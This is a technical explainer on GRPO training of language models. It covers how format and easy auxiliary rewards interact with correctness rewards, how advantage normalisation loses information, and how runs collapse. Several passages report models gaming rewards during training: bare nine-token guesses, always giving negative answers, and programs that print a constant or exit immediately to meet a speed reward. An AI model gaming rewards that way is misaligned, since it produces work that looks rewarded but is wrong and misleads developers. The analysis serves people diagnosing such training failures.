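Giving format less weight helps in the group above. With a reward of 1 for correctness and *w* for format, the mean is (1 + 4*w*) / 8, so a wrong response with tags is above average only when *w* is greater than 0.25. At *w* = 0.1, the correct response gets an advantage of +2.62, wrong responses with tags get −0.24, and wrong responses without tags get −0.56.

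Now suppose that no response is correct and four of the eight have the tags. Four totals are *w* and four are 0, so both the mean and the standard deviation are *w*/2. The advantages are

$$\frac{w - w/2}{w/2} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - w/2}{w/2} = -1$$

for any positive *w*. A format weight of 0.001 gives the same update as a weight of 1. The same cancellation occurs in every group with only two different totals, because the distance between them appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Only the number of responses at each level matters.

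Groups with no correct answer are common when a task is hard. As calculated in the previous section, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time produces no correct answer in 85% of groups of eight. A format weight of 0.1 limits the influence of format mainly on problems that the model sometimes solves. In the group with one correct answer, the advantages of wrong responses with and without tags differ by 0.32. In the group with no correct answer, they differ by 2, more than six times as much. On problems the model always fails, the update trains only format, and the low weight does not make that update smaller.

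Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, derives this cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails and tests it on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The auxiliary reward was for predicting what the agent would observe next, not for format. Wang trained with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on this reward. The advantages reached a magnitude of about 7 to 9 in all three runs, with no trend across the weights, and every run ended with a task success rate of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the prediction reward.

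Those advantages are larger than a group of eight whole responses can produce, because Wang's software standardised rewards across a pool of up to 200 individual steps. The algebra is the same for a format reward on single responses, but the effect may differ in size.

The cancellation is exact only if nothing else in the total reward varies within the group. Wang's agents were also penalised for invalid actions, so the result applies when the prediction reward accounts for most of the variation. The small constant in the denominator, 0.000001 in Wang's runs, also keeps the cancellation from being exact. With half the responses in the right format and a weight of 0.001, the standard deviation is 500 times that constant, so the advantages are still almost exactly +1 and −1. They fall to about a third of that size only when the weight is reduced to 0.000001.

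Omitting the division by the standard deviation restores the effect of the weight. The advantages in the group with no correct answer become +*w*/2 and −*w*/2, or ±0.05 at a weight of 0.1. Hugging Face's TRL library offers this as a setting, but its documentation warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the scale of the rewards.

### When every response has the right format

Once the model has learned the format completely, adding the format reward does not obscure correctness, because every response in a group receives the same format reward. Suppose all eight responses in a group have the tags and none is correct. Every total is 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages would also be zero with the correctness reward alone.

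If one of the eight responses is correct, the totals are one 2 and seven 1s. The mean is 1.125, and the correct response is again 0.875 above it. Its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38, exactly as with the correctness reward alone. Whatever its weight, the saturated format reward adds the same amount to every response, and subtracting the mean removes it. If correctness stops improving after format has saturated, the cause is more likely a shortage of groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because the constant format reward doesn't change the advantages.

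Format can still have a large influence just before it saturates. If seven of the eight responses have the tags and none is correct, the one without tags gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. At a format success rate of 98%, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one response without tags. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern for correctness, in which most advantages shrink towards zero as GRPO makes a model more accurate, while the few remaining failures get large negative ones.

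Hugging Face's library logs the share of responses whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero. This share can rise sharply even if the model solves just as many problems as before, because groups with no correct answers usually still vary in reward until all their responses follow the format. Developers can avoid misreading the rise by counting the groups in which the correctness reward itself varies.

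The same advantages in one update can lead to different outcomes over many updates. After the update in the eight-response example, the model might learn the tags while still solving the problem one time in eight, and the full correctness signal would then return. It might instead learn to write tagged guesses, so that later groups rarely contain a correct answer to reinforce. Predicting which will happen requires following the policy over repeated updates, as Li and colleagues do in a simplified model.

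### How many different groups produce the same update

Liu and colleagues measure the loss of information by counting how many different sets of advantages GRPO can produce. Their smallest case, also used in the first section, has two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. Ignoring order, there are six possible pairs of total rewards, but they produce only two sets of advantages. With the sample standard deviation, the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, while (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all give zeros.

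They also give a case with three responses that each have a total reward of 1. Two earned only the first reward and the third earned only the second. If the first reward is for format and the second for correctness, the group contains two wrong answers with tags and one correct answer without them. Because the totals are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from having solved the problem. Standardising each reward separately and adding the results with equal weights would still give zero, because the format and correctness advantages are exact opposites.

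For two such rewards, one can count the possibilities at each step of the calculation:

| | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different combinations of the two rewards | 10 | 35 | 165 |
| After adding the rewards | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| After subtracting the mean | 3 | 10 | 36 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 2 | 7 | 29 |

In groups of four or eight, adding the rewards together causes most of the loss. In groups of eight, omitting the division by the standard deviation raises the number of distinct sets of advantages from 29 to 36, which fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that this change adds only a few. The change also doesn't help the group of three, where the totals are equal and every advantage is still zero.

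The count is a rough guide to how much the loss matters, because it treats every merged pair of groups as equally serious and ignores how often each occurs. Liu and colleagues argue that (0, 2) should produce a stronger update than (0, 1), because the better response earned both rewards. Although they dispute the strength of the update, GRPO favors the better response in both cases. But in the silent group of three, GRPO does not favor the correct response at all.

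### Correct answers with negative advantages

In the eight-response example with a lenient parser, the correct response had a positive advantage. But *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correct response can get a negative advantage, so the first update lowers its probability.

Their proof gives correctness a reward of 0 or 1 with a positive weight α. The auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their weights are positive and add up to 1. The group must contain both correct and incorrect responses, and their totals must not all be equal. Let *p* be the share of correct responses, and let $\bar{r}_1$ and $\bar{r}_0$ be the average weighted auxiliary reward of the correct and incorrect ones. The correct responses then have an average total of α + $\bar{r}_1$, while the group as a whole has the average

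$$\mu = \alpha p + p\,\bar{r}_1 + (1-p)\,\bar{r}_0$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(\alpha + \bar{r}_1) - \mu = (1-p)(\alpha + \bar{r}_1 - \bar{r}_0)$$

This is negative when α, the reward for correctness, is smaller than $\bar{r}_0 - \bar{r}_1$, the amount by which the average auxiliary reward of incorrect responses exceeds that of correct ones. The average reward of the correct responses is then below the group mean, so at least one of them has a negative advantage. Because the auxiliary rewards cannot differ by more than 1, this can happen only if α is less than 1.

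For example, suppose correctness is worth 0.5 and format is worth 1. In a group of eight responses, one is correct without tags, six are wrong with tags, and one is wrong without them. The wrong responses average 0.86 for format and the correct one gets 0, a gap larger than the 0.5 it earns for correctness. The total rewards have a mean of 0.8125 and a standard deviation of 0.348. After normalisation, the correct response has an advantage of −0.90, while each wrong response with tags has an advantage of +0.54.

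The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Yan and colleagues present it as both. A single correct response can fall below the group mean even when the correct responses average above it. Suppose that the two rewards have equal weights and that five responses are correct with tags, one is correct without them, and two are wrong with tags. The mean total reward is 1.625, and the correct response without tags gets an advantage of −1.29. A developer might want to penalise that response, since the model can evidently solve the problem in the required format. But the two wrong responses get the same advantage, which is harder to justify.

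The proof also assumes that correctness and the auxiliary rewards are independent, although the algebra does not depend on this. Under independence, the condition would be unlikely to hold in large groups, because correct and incorrect responses would have nearly the same average auxiliary reward. In small groups, the averages can differ enough by chance to meet the condition. The problem is more likely to persist when the rewards conflict, for instance when correct solutions tend to be long and the auxiliary reward favors short ones.

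Yan and colleagues tested such a combination on a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof received +1 if it was valid and −1 if not, plus two rewards, each between −1 and +1, for brevity and for avoiding repetition. All three had equal weights, so a long, repetitive but valid proof could total close to −1, and a short, invalid proof without repetition could total close to +1.

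The table compares three ways of training the model, with results averaged over ten runs. In the third, correctness alone determines the sign of the advantage on problems with a low success rate, and the other rewards affect only its size.

| Training | MiniF2F, share proved | MathOlympiadBench, problems solved | PutnamBench, problems solved | Average length on MiniF2F, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
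| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 | 9,641 |
| GRPO, rewards added | 83.2% | 59 | 24 | 7,903 |
| Sign set by correctness | 85.3% | 62 | 31 | 9,008 |

Adding the rewards made the proofs shorter but slightly lowered accuracy on all three tests. The drops were far too small to count as a training collapse. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of negative advantages on valid proofs, because adding the rewards changed the advantages of every other response too, and the last version was trained on a larger share of difficult problems than the other two.

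## How the easier reward can drive correctness down

One misdirected update may not do lasting harm, because later groups can correct it. Correctness falls permanently when a less accurate kind of response earns a higher total reward on average, since further training makes that response more common. Li and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model with two rewards, and produced a similar failure in language models. Their runs rewarded brevity, speed or negative answers instead of tags, so we need a further argument to show when a format reward would have the same effect.

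### A policy with three choices

The model has a single prompt and a policy that chooses among three actions, which can be thought of as an empty response, a guess and a worked solution. An empty response earns neither reward. A guess always earns the easy reward and is also correct with probability η. A worked solution earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it misses the easy reward, for example because it is too long, and is correct with probability ρ. Li and colleagues call η the compatibility of the two rewards and ρ the primary success rate.

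With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and each reward worth 1, the outcomes are:

| Response | Both rewards | Easy reward only | Correctness only | Neither | Average total | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 10% |
| Worked solution | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 91% |

The worked solution is correct nine times as often as the guess, but it earns slightly less total reward because it sometimes fails and earns none, while the guess always earns some.

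The same comparison holds for any rule *f* that pays equally for either reward alone. If *f*(1, 0) is the payment for one reward and *f*(0, 0) the payment for none, the guess is ahead by

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{guess}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{worked}}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. A policy that switches entirely from worked solutions to guesses gains 0.09 in total reward, while its correctness falls by (1 − η)ρ, or 0.81. A more reliable solver gains less reward from switching and loses more correctness. At ρ = 0.99, the gain is 0.009 and the loss is 0.891.

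### Why the guess wins from any starting point

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the average GRPO update, without sampling noise. It assumes that η and ρ are both below 1, that a response earning one reward scores higher than a response earning none, and that a response earning two scores at least as high as a response earning one. Under these assumptions, the probability of guessing tends to 1 from any starting policy, even one that nearly always works the problem out.

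The proof tracks the three adjustable scores that set the action probabilities. An average update changes an action's score by α*pm*, where α is the step size, *p* is the action's probability and *m* is the average advantage of a response that takes that action. Raising one response's reward while the rest of the group stays the same never lowers its advantage, so comparing rewards is enough. Suppose a guess and a worked solution are compared under the same random draws. With probability η, both responses earn both rewards. Otherwise the guess earns the easy reward, and the worked solution earns either an equal reward for correctness or nothing. The guess never earns less and sometimes earns more, so its average advantage is higher.

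Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the products *pm* of the three actions also sum to zero. The guess has the highest average advantage and the empty response the lowest, so the guess always gains on the empty response, which eventually disappears. Worked solutions may also become more common at first, and can gain on guesses if they start out much more frequent. But once the empty responses are gone, the two remaining products must cancel, so the guess has a positive average advantage and the worked solution a negative one, however small the difference in reward.

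Li and colleagues traced this numerically for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 with groups of eight. They started the policy at 50% empty responses, 5% guesses and 45% worked solutions. Worked solutions first became more common, but then guesses took over, passing 99% of responses after 10,235 updates. Correctness therefore rises before it falls, so early improvement doesn't prove that a combination of rewards is safe. With correctness weighted 0.9 and the easy reward 0.1, the final policy scores about 0.19, while a policy that produced only worked solutions would score 0.83.

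The result also holds for Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and for exact policy gradient, which uses average rewards and has no groups. The guess takes over because it has the highest summed reward, and all three methods find the response with the highest sum. The takeover therefore does not depend on the information GRPO loses when it normalises the sum.

The theorem describes the limit of training, which can take many updates to approach. With ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, starting from a policy with 1% guesses, guesses took about a million updates to take over. If ρ or η is exactly 1, guesses and worked solutions earn the same total reward on average, and whichever was more common at the start takes over.

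### When careful work can carry the tags

Li and colleagues do not apply their model to tags, which do not fit its assumption that a worked solution usually misses the easy reward. Tags take only a few tokens, so a worked solution can include them every time. If it did so in the example above, it would earn an average of 1 + 0.91 = 1.91, against 1.10 for the guess. The proof requires the guess to earn at least as much as the worked solution under equal luck. That would no longer hold, and the summed reward would favor careful work.

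This argument extends beyond the paper's model to any two kinds of response. Let *c* be the probability that a response is correct and *f* the probability that it earns the format reward. With equal weights, guessing has the higher average total only if

$$f_{\text{guess}} - f_{\text{worked}} > c_{\text{worked}} - c_{\text{guess}}$$

An easy format reward can drive correctness down only if it conflicts with the correctness reward, so that careful work loses more format reward than it gains in correctness reward.

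A length limit can make guessing earn more reward than careful work. Suppose a model finishes a worked solution within the token limit 60% of the time, closes its tags whenever it finishes, and is correct in half of those cases. A worked solution then earns 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 on average, while a tagged guess that is correct 5% of the time earns 1.00 + 0.05 = 1.05. If a higher limit lets the model finish 90% of its solutions with the same accuracy, a worked solution earns 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35, which is more than the guess earns.

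Even with a generous limit, the model can learn to guess on problems it cannot solve. Careful work on these problems earns no extra correctness reward, so if it carries any risk of breaking the format, guessing earns more on average. The model might then carry this habit over to problems it could have solved.

The inequality also doesn't determine how long learning takes. If worked solutions almost never carry the tags at the start, while guesses often do, the model may write tagged guesses for a long time before it finds the better combination of worked solutions and tags. Correctness would then appear to plateau or dip temporarily.

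### Runs with brevity, negative answers and fast programs

Li and colleagues trained each model once on correctness alone and once on the sum of correctness and an easy reward. Both runs used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, 500 steps and no KL penalty. The mathematics problems came from a hard portion of Big-Math, with an easier selection for the two Llama models. Each programming problem had an extra test with a large input and a human reference solution that took at least 10 milliseconds.

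The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Easy reward | Model | Before training | Correctness only | Rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative final answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Negative final answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
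| Negative final answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.081 |
| Negative final answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.075 |
| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

Brevity is the most realistic of these rewards for mathematics, since developers want shorter answers. With the rewards added, both Qwen models learned to write answers of about nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller one wrote only the word "Answer" and a boxed 1. When trained on correctness alone, the same model reached the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens.

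Qwen3-4B's score of 0.220 is far below the 0.634 it reached when rewarded for correctness alone, but well above the 0.076 it had before training. The starting score was low partly because the runs capped responses at 512 tokens. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so the cap probably truncated most of them. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved only 5% of the problems in single attempts under the same cap, but 54% under a cap of 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues call a run collapsed if the easy behavior takes over and correctness ends far below that of the correctness-only run. By that definition, a model can collapse and still end up better than it started. They also report that Qwen3-1.7B's correctness fell during its run, after the rate of short answers had risen.

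Training led to guessing because, at the held-out rates, guessing earned a higher sum of the correctness and brevity rewards. Every response from the collapsed Qwen3-4B was short and 20.7% were correct, for an average total of 1.21. The model trained on correctness alone was correct 50.3% of the time, but only 19.9% of its responses were short, for a total of 0.70. Even the model trained with the paper's remedy, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, would have scored 1.14 by this measure.

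The theorem does not cover a rule that rewards only responses that are both correct and short, since a short wrong answer gets no reward. Yet training Qwen3-4B with this rule also led to nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.219. About a fifth of bare guesses were correct and short, compared with 12% of the responses from the correctness-only model, so this rule also favored guessing.

The **negative answers** reward represents a flaw in a grader rather than something a developer would want. Only about 5% of the reference answers were negative, so a response could rarely earn both rewards. All four models in the table learned to give a negative answer at least 99% of the time. The Llama runs are the clearest training collapses in the paper, because those models could already solve most of the problems and lost nearly all of that ability. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy stayed within 2% of the correctness-only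 run for most of training, then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for that run.

Rewarding **fast programs** had a milder effect. Qwen3-4B solved fewer problems than before training, but the share of its programs that were both correct and faster than the reference solution rose from 11% to 20%, compared with 16% after correctness-only training. The reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds was much more destructive, because no correct program in the held-out tests ran that quickly. Under this reward, over 90% of the programs from both models exited almost immediately, and some printed a constant without reading the input.

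### How reliable and how lasting the takeover was

The easier reward took over completely in only some runs. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the sum of the correctness reward and a 128-token brevity reward, its single-attempt accuracy ended between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.551 before training and 0.766 after training on correctness alone. The model trained on the sum had learned to reason within the limit. But a run with another rule, which gives every response the same advantage as the sum does, ended in bare answers of 6 to 8 tokens and an accuracy below 0.30. Since the advantages were the same, the difference between the two runs was probably due to chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B went back and forth when trained with a brevity reward. Its typical response shrank from 586 tokens to 9 before recovering, and its final accuracy was 0.579.

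A collapse can also be hard to see in the accuracy curve. Llama-3.2-3B could solve about 6% of the hard problems before it was trained on them. After training, it solved 17.2% in the run with both rewards and 20.1% in the correctness-only run. The scores are close, but the typical answer from the model trained with both rewards was eight tokens long. On problems this hard, a model that guesses scores nearly as well as one that reasons, so the difference is visible only in the responses.

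Once a model has stopped reasoning, removing the easy reward may not bring the reasoning back. One of Li and colleagues' baselines lowers the weight on brevity whenever more than half the responses are short. After short responses took over, the weight reached zero within about twenty steps, and the model trained on correctness alone from then on. Qwen3-4B still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. GRPO can reinforce only responses the model samples, and a model that always guesses produces no worked solutions.

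A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. Qwen3-4B still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01. With a coefficient of 1, it kept producing long responses, but its single-attempt accuracy rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

### A length limit that most solutions exceeded

Liu and colleagues studied a similar conflict with a much higher length limit. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a hard cap of 8,000 tokens.

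The length reward nearly reached its maximum after about 100 training steps, and correctness dipped as the length reward rose. The same dip occurred under a method that normalises each reward separately, so the conflict between the rewards probably caused it, rather than GRPO's normalisation of their sum. Correctness under GRPO then recovered, but it began to decline after about 400 training steps, and the longest responses in each batch became much longer.

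The trained model did worse than the original mainly on AIME, the test where the most responses had been over the limit:

| Test | Responses over 4,000 tokens before training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 91.5% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Olympiad Bench | 70.1% | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| AMC | 67.5% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Minerva | 51.4% | 38.4% | 43.5% |
| MATH | 35.0% | 84.3% | 83.6% |

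The evaluation allowed 32,000 tokens, so truncation does not explain the loss on AIME. Two larger models also lost accuracy on AIME, from 55.4% to 50.2% and from 63.7% to 54.6%. This fits the idea that a length reward lowers accuracy most where good solutions are long. But on AMC, where two-thirds of the original responses were too long, accuracy rose slightly, so many of those responses evidently contained more text than the problem required.

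The cause of the decline after step 400 is still unclear. Liu and colleagues attribute it to inaccurate advantages, and it did not occur with their own method. However, that method also standardises advantages across the whole batch, so the comparison changes two things at once. They also did not train on the correctness reward alone, so correctness might have declined after step 400 even without the length reward. Li and colleagues' mechanism does not obviously explain the decline, because the length reward had been near its maximum for 300 steps by then and could separate only a few responses. Those few may still have mattered, since a rare failure in a group gets a large negative advantage.

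### A search agent with five rewards

In a smaller and less controlled example, Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One rewarded overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text. The other three penalized the number of searches, repeated searches, and malformed tool calls, the last being the only part that concerned format.

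Between about steps 500 and 1,000, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score reached about 0.50. By then the agent was making only about one search per question. At step 1,302 the run broke down completely, with responses hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run broke down again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that the cause was rewarding good conduct independently of correctness.

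The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Many of the project's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives an average over six datasets a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, close to the size of the reported drop. Verma also trained the agent on answer overlap alone, and that run collapsed by about step 600, earlier than the run with five rewards. So the extra rewards cannot be the only source of instability in this agent, and they may even have delayed the collapse.

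### Failures with a format reward

Fewer results concern format itself, and most of them describe a plateau. The clearest conflict between format and careful work appears in *FrameThinker* (He, Qu et al., 2025), where a model answers questions about long videos over several turns. At each turn, the model can request frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its final answer. The researchers first taught the model to write these actions by imitation, then trained it with GRPO.

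When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped requesting frames. An immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earned the format reward. Each additional action risked a format error, which would reduce the whole reward to zero.

As an invented example, suppose the model writes a valid action 90% of the time. A guess needs one action and is right 25% of the time. A careful answer needs four actions, which are all valid 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. When they are, the answer is right half the time.

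| | Immediate guess | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.23 | 0.66 × 0.50 = 0.33 |
| Accuracy and format rewards | 0.90 × 1.25 = 1.13 | 0.66 × 1.50 = 0.98 |

Adding the format reward reverses the order. He, Qu and colleagues dropped it from their final design. An invalid action still ended the attempt and lost the accuracy reward, so training still favored correctly written actions.

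A strict format can also limit what a model learns without making the model worse. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train ten base models on school and competition mathematics. It found that requiring a rigid format, such as an answer in a box, discouraged exploration and lowered the accuracy the models eventually reached, especially in models that had trouble following instructions at the start. Such a model may often solve a problem but leave out the box, so a strict rule discourages some of its correct solutions. Zeng and colleagues therefore based the reward only on correctness, and all ten models improved.

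Loosening the format requirement can also cause problems. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, a loose version of the format reward required only a tagged block of reasoning. The model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer, and its responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter version that also required answer tags and a proper end to the response stopped this. The result is compatible with the finding in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, because the box requirement there ruled out some good solutions, while the stricter format in *Ring-Zero* ruled out text that contributed nothing to the answer.

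According to Verma, the failure developers report most often is a format reward of 1.0 with an accuracy of exactly zero. Verma explains that the model learns to earn the reward within its reach and then stops improving, and illustrates this with a sketched curve rather than data from a run. Accuracy in this case does not collapse, because it starts near zero and stays there. The format reward may not be what keeps accuracy low, since it has no effect on the advantages once every response earns it in full.

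## Collapses with other causes

A run that rewards both format and correctness can also fail for reasons other than competition between the two. Most groups may stop providing a training signal, or the updates may make correct responses less likely. The software that samples responses and the software that trains on them may compute different probabilities for the same response, or responses may grow until a length limit cuts off the answer. If a developer plots only total reward and accuracy, several of these failures look much like an easy reward taking over.

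### Groups that stop providing a signal

As a model improves, all of its rollouts succeed on more of the training problems, so more groups are silent. Bay and Yearick found that the share of silent groups rose towards 1 during training and almost exactly matched the average of $p^G + (1-p)^G$ over the problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) recorded a smaller rise, from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, in a GRPO run on the MATH problems with eight rollouts per problem.

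In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured silent groups and accuracy in the same run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, so the share that still provided a signal fell by about half. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, levelled off, peaking at 46.3% at step 750 and slipping to 43.0% by step 1,090.

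Silent groups explain the plateau better than they explain the later decline, because a zero advantage gives the policy no gradient to follow. Choosing the best of many checkpoints as the peak also exaggerates any decline after it. The KL penalty, if the run used one, is another possible cause. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty still has a gradient when every advantage is zero. In a silent group, it therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference model with no reward gradient to oppose it.

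Tan and colleagues also trained the model on an easier reward, for which a second language model scored the reasoning in each response as 0, 0.5 or 1. The second model tended to give longer responses higher scores. Accuracy reached 44.0% in the first 300 steps, and then the responses quickly grew longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum. By contrast, the run that rewarded only correct answers lost about three points of accuracy over 340 steps.

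He and colleagues propose monitoring the share of silent groups directly, with a metric they call the Advantage Collapse Rate:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\sigma_j < 10^{-6}\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of groups in the batch and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in group *j*. In the main experiments, with eight rollouts per problem, the average of this rate ranged from 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for a half-billion-parameter one.

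Across 245 training configurations, the average rate over the first 100 steps predicted final accuracy on MATH-500 fairly well:

$$\text{final accuracy} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}_{100}$$

The fit predicts a final accuracy of about 45% for a run with 20% silent groups and about 34% for one with 60%. It explains 62% of the variation in accuracy, but it does not show that silent groups caused the difference, because the configurations also varied in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect accuracy in other ways.

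An experiment by He and colleagues gives better evidence of causation. Their method, AVSPO, adds invented rewards to a silent group when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. In an all-correct group, the invented rewards are below 1, so the real responses get positive advantages. In an all-wrong group, the invented rewards are small and positive, so the real responses get negative advantages. If 40% of groups are silent when AVSPO adds these rewards, the advantages are +0.73 and −0.73 respectively.

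A model can learn even from an all-correct group, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight attempts right 43% of the time. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over five seeds.

| Groups given invented rewards | Accuracy on MATH-500 | All-wrong groups | All-correct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 58.6% | 24.8% | 15.2% |
| All-wrong only | 63.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
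| All-correct only | 60.8% | 23.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 67.2% | 8.7% | 6.3% |

All-wrong and all-correct groups therefore both seem to limit learning, but they need different fixes. Many all-wrong groups suggest the problems are too hard or the parser is rejecting correct answers. If many groups are all-correct, the problems are probably now too easy. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by plotting each group's mean reward against its standard deviation. In its runs, which trained agents to operate phone apps, the low-variance groups were mostly near a mean reward of 1.

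### Correct responses that become less likely

GRPO gives correct responses positive advantages, which should make them more likely. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that search agents often become less likely to repeat them. They use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the log-likelihood of a correct response falls or barely rises during training.

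According to their analysis, the collapse occurs because correct and incorrect responses often start alike. The agent writes a search query, reads the results and then searches again or answers. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. Because every token in a response shares one advantage, a wrong final answer also lowers the probability of the good query before it.

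If all the responses began with the same query and had the same length, the upward and downward pushes on that query would cancel. In practice, the queries are often similar but not identical. The push on a token's score is also proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it is seven times as strong at a probability of 0.3 as at 0.9. An unlikely wrong response can therefore be pushed down harder than a likely correct one is pushed up, and part of that downward push carries over to the correct response because the model represents the two similarly. As responses become less likely, the pushes grow, which makes the responses even less likely.

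Deng and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions with a search engine. With ordinary GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they describe in most detail, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat, then declined steadily between steps 60 and 120 even though the reward was still rising. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew and the reward began to fall.

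Entropy rose slowly and then surged before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed. The steady length is evidence that a reward for short or long answers did not come to dominate training.

To test their explanation, Deng and colleagues penalized updates that made a search or answer less likely when the response containing it had a zero or positive advantage. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 on seven question sets with the penalty, compared with 0.350 at its best checkpoint before collapse under ordinary GRPO.

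These results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it, because the penalty also restrains the policy in general, so another restraint might have worked too. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists other proposed causes of collapse in search agents, including numerical instability, rollouts unlike anything the model has learned from, and rewards that are too sparse. Any of these could explain why Verma's search agent collapsed when trained on answer overlap alone.

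### Too little randomness, or too much

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, restate a result from earlier work that shows when an update reduces entropy. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for each choice, the change in entropy *H* is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

where η is the step size, π(*a*) the probability of choice *a* and *A*(*a*) its advantage. Suppose two choices have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely one has an advantage of +0.1 and the unlikely one −0.9, the covariance is 0.198 and entropy falls by 0.198η. With the signs reversed, entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy therefore tends to fall when the model already favors the responses that earn rewards.

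A policy can collapse onto one answer without losing accuracy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO to train a toy policy with three correct answers, and the policy settled on one of them even when all three started out equally likely. One answer happened to appear more often in the early samples, so it was reinforced more, and the others eventually became too rare to recover. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout.

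The loss of randomness does more harm when the model settles on wrong answers. In the training run examined in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was almost fully confident in both its correct and incorrect responses by step 240. Problems that the model always gets wrong in the same way then produce only silent groups. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links this kind of failure to training too long on worked examples before reinforcement learning. At the worst point in its experiments, 85% of groups were silent.

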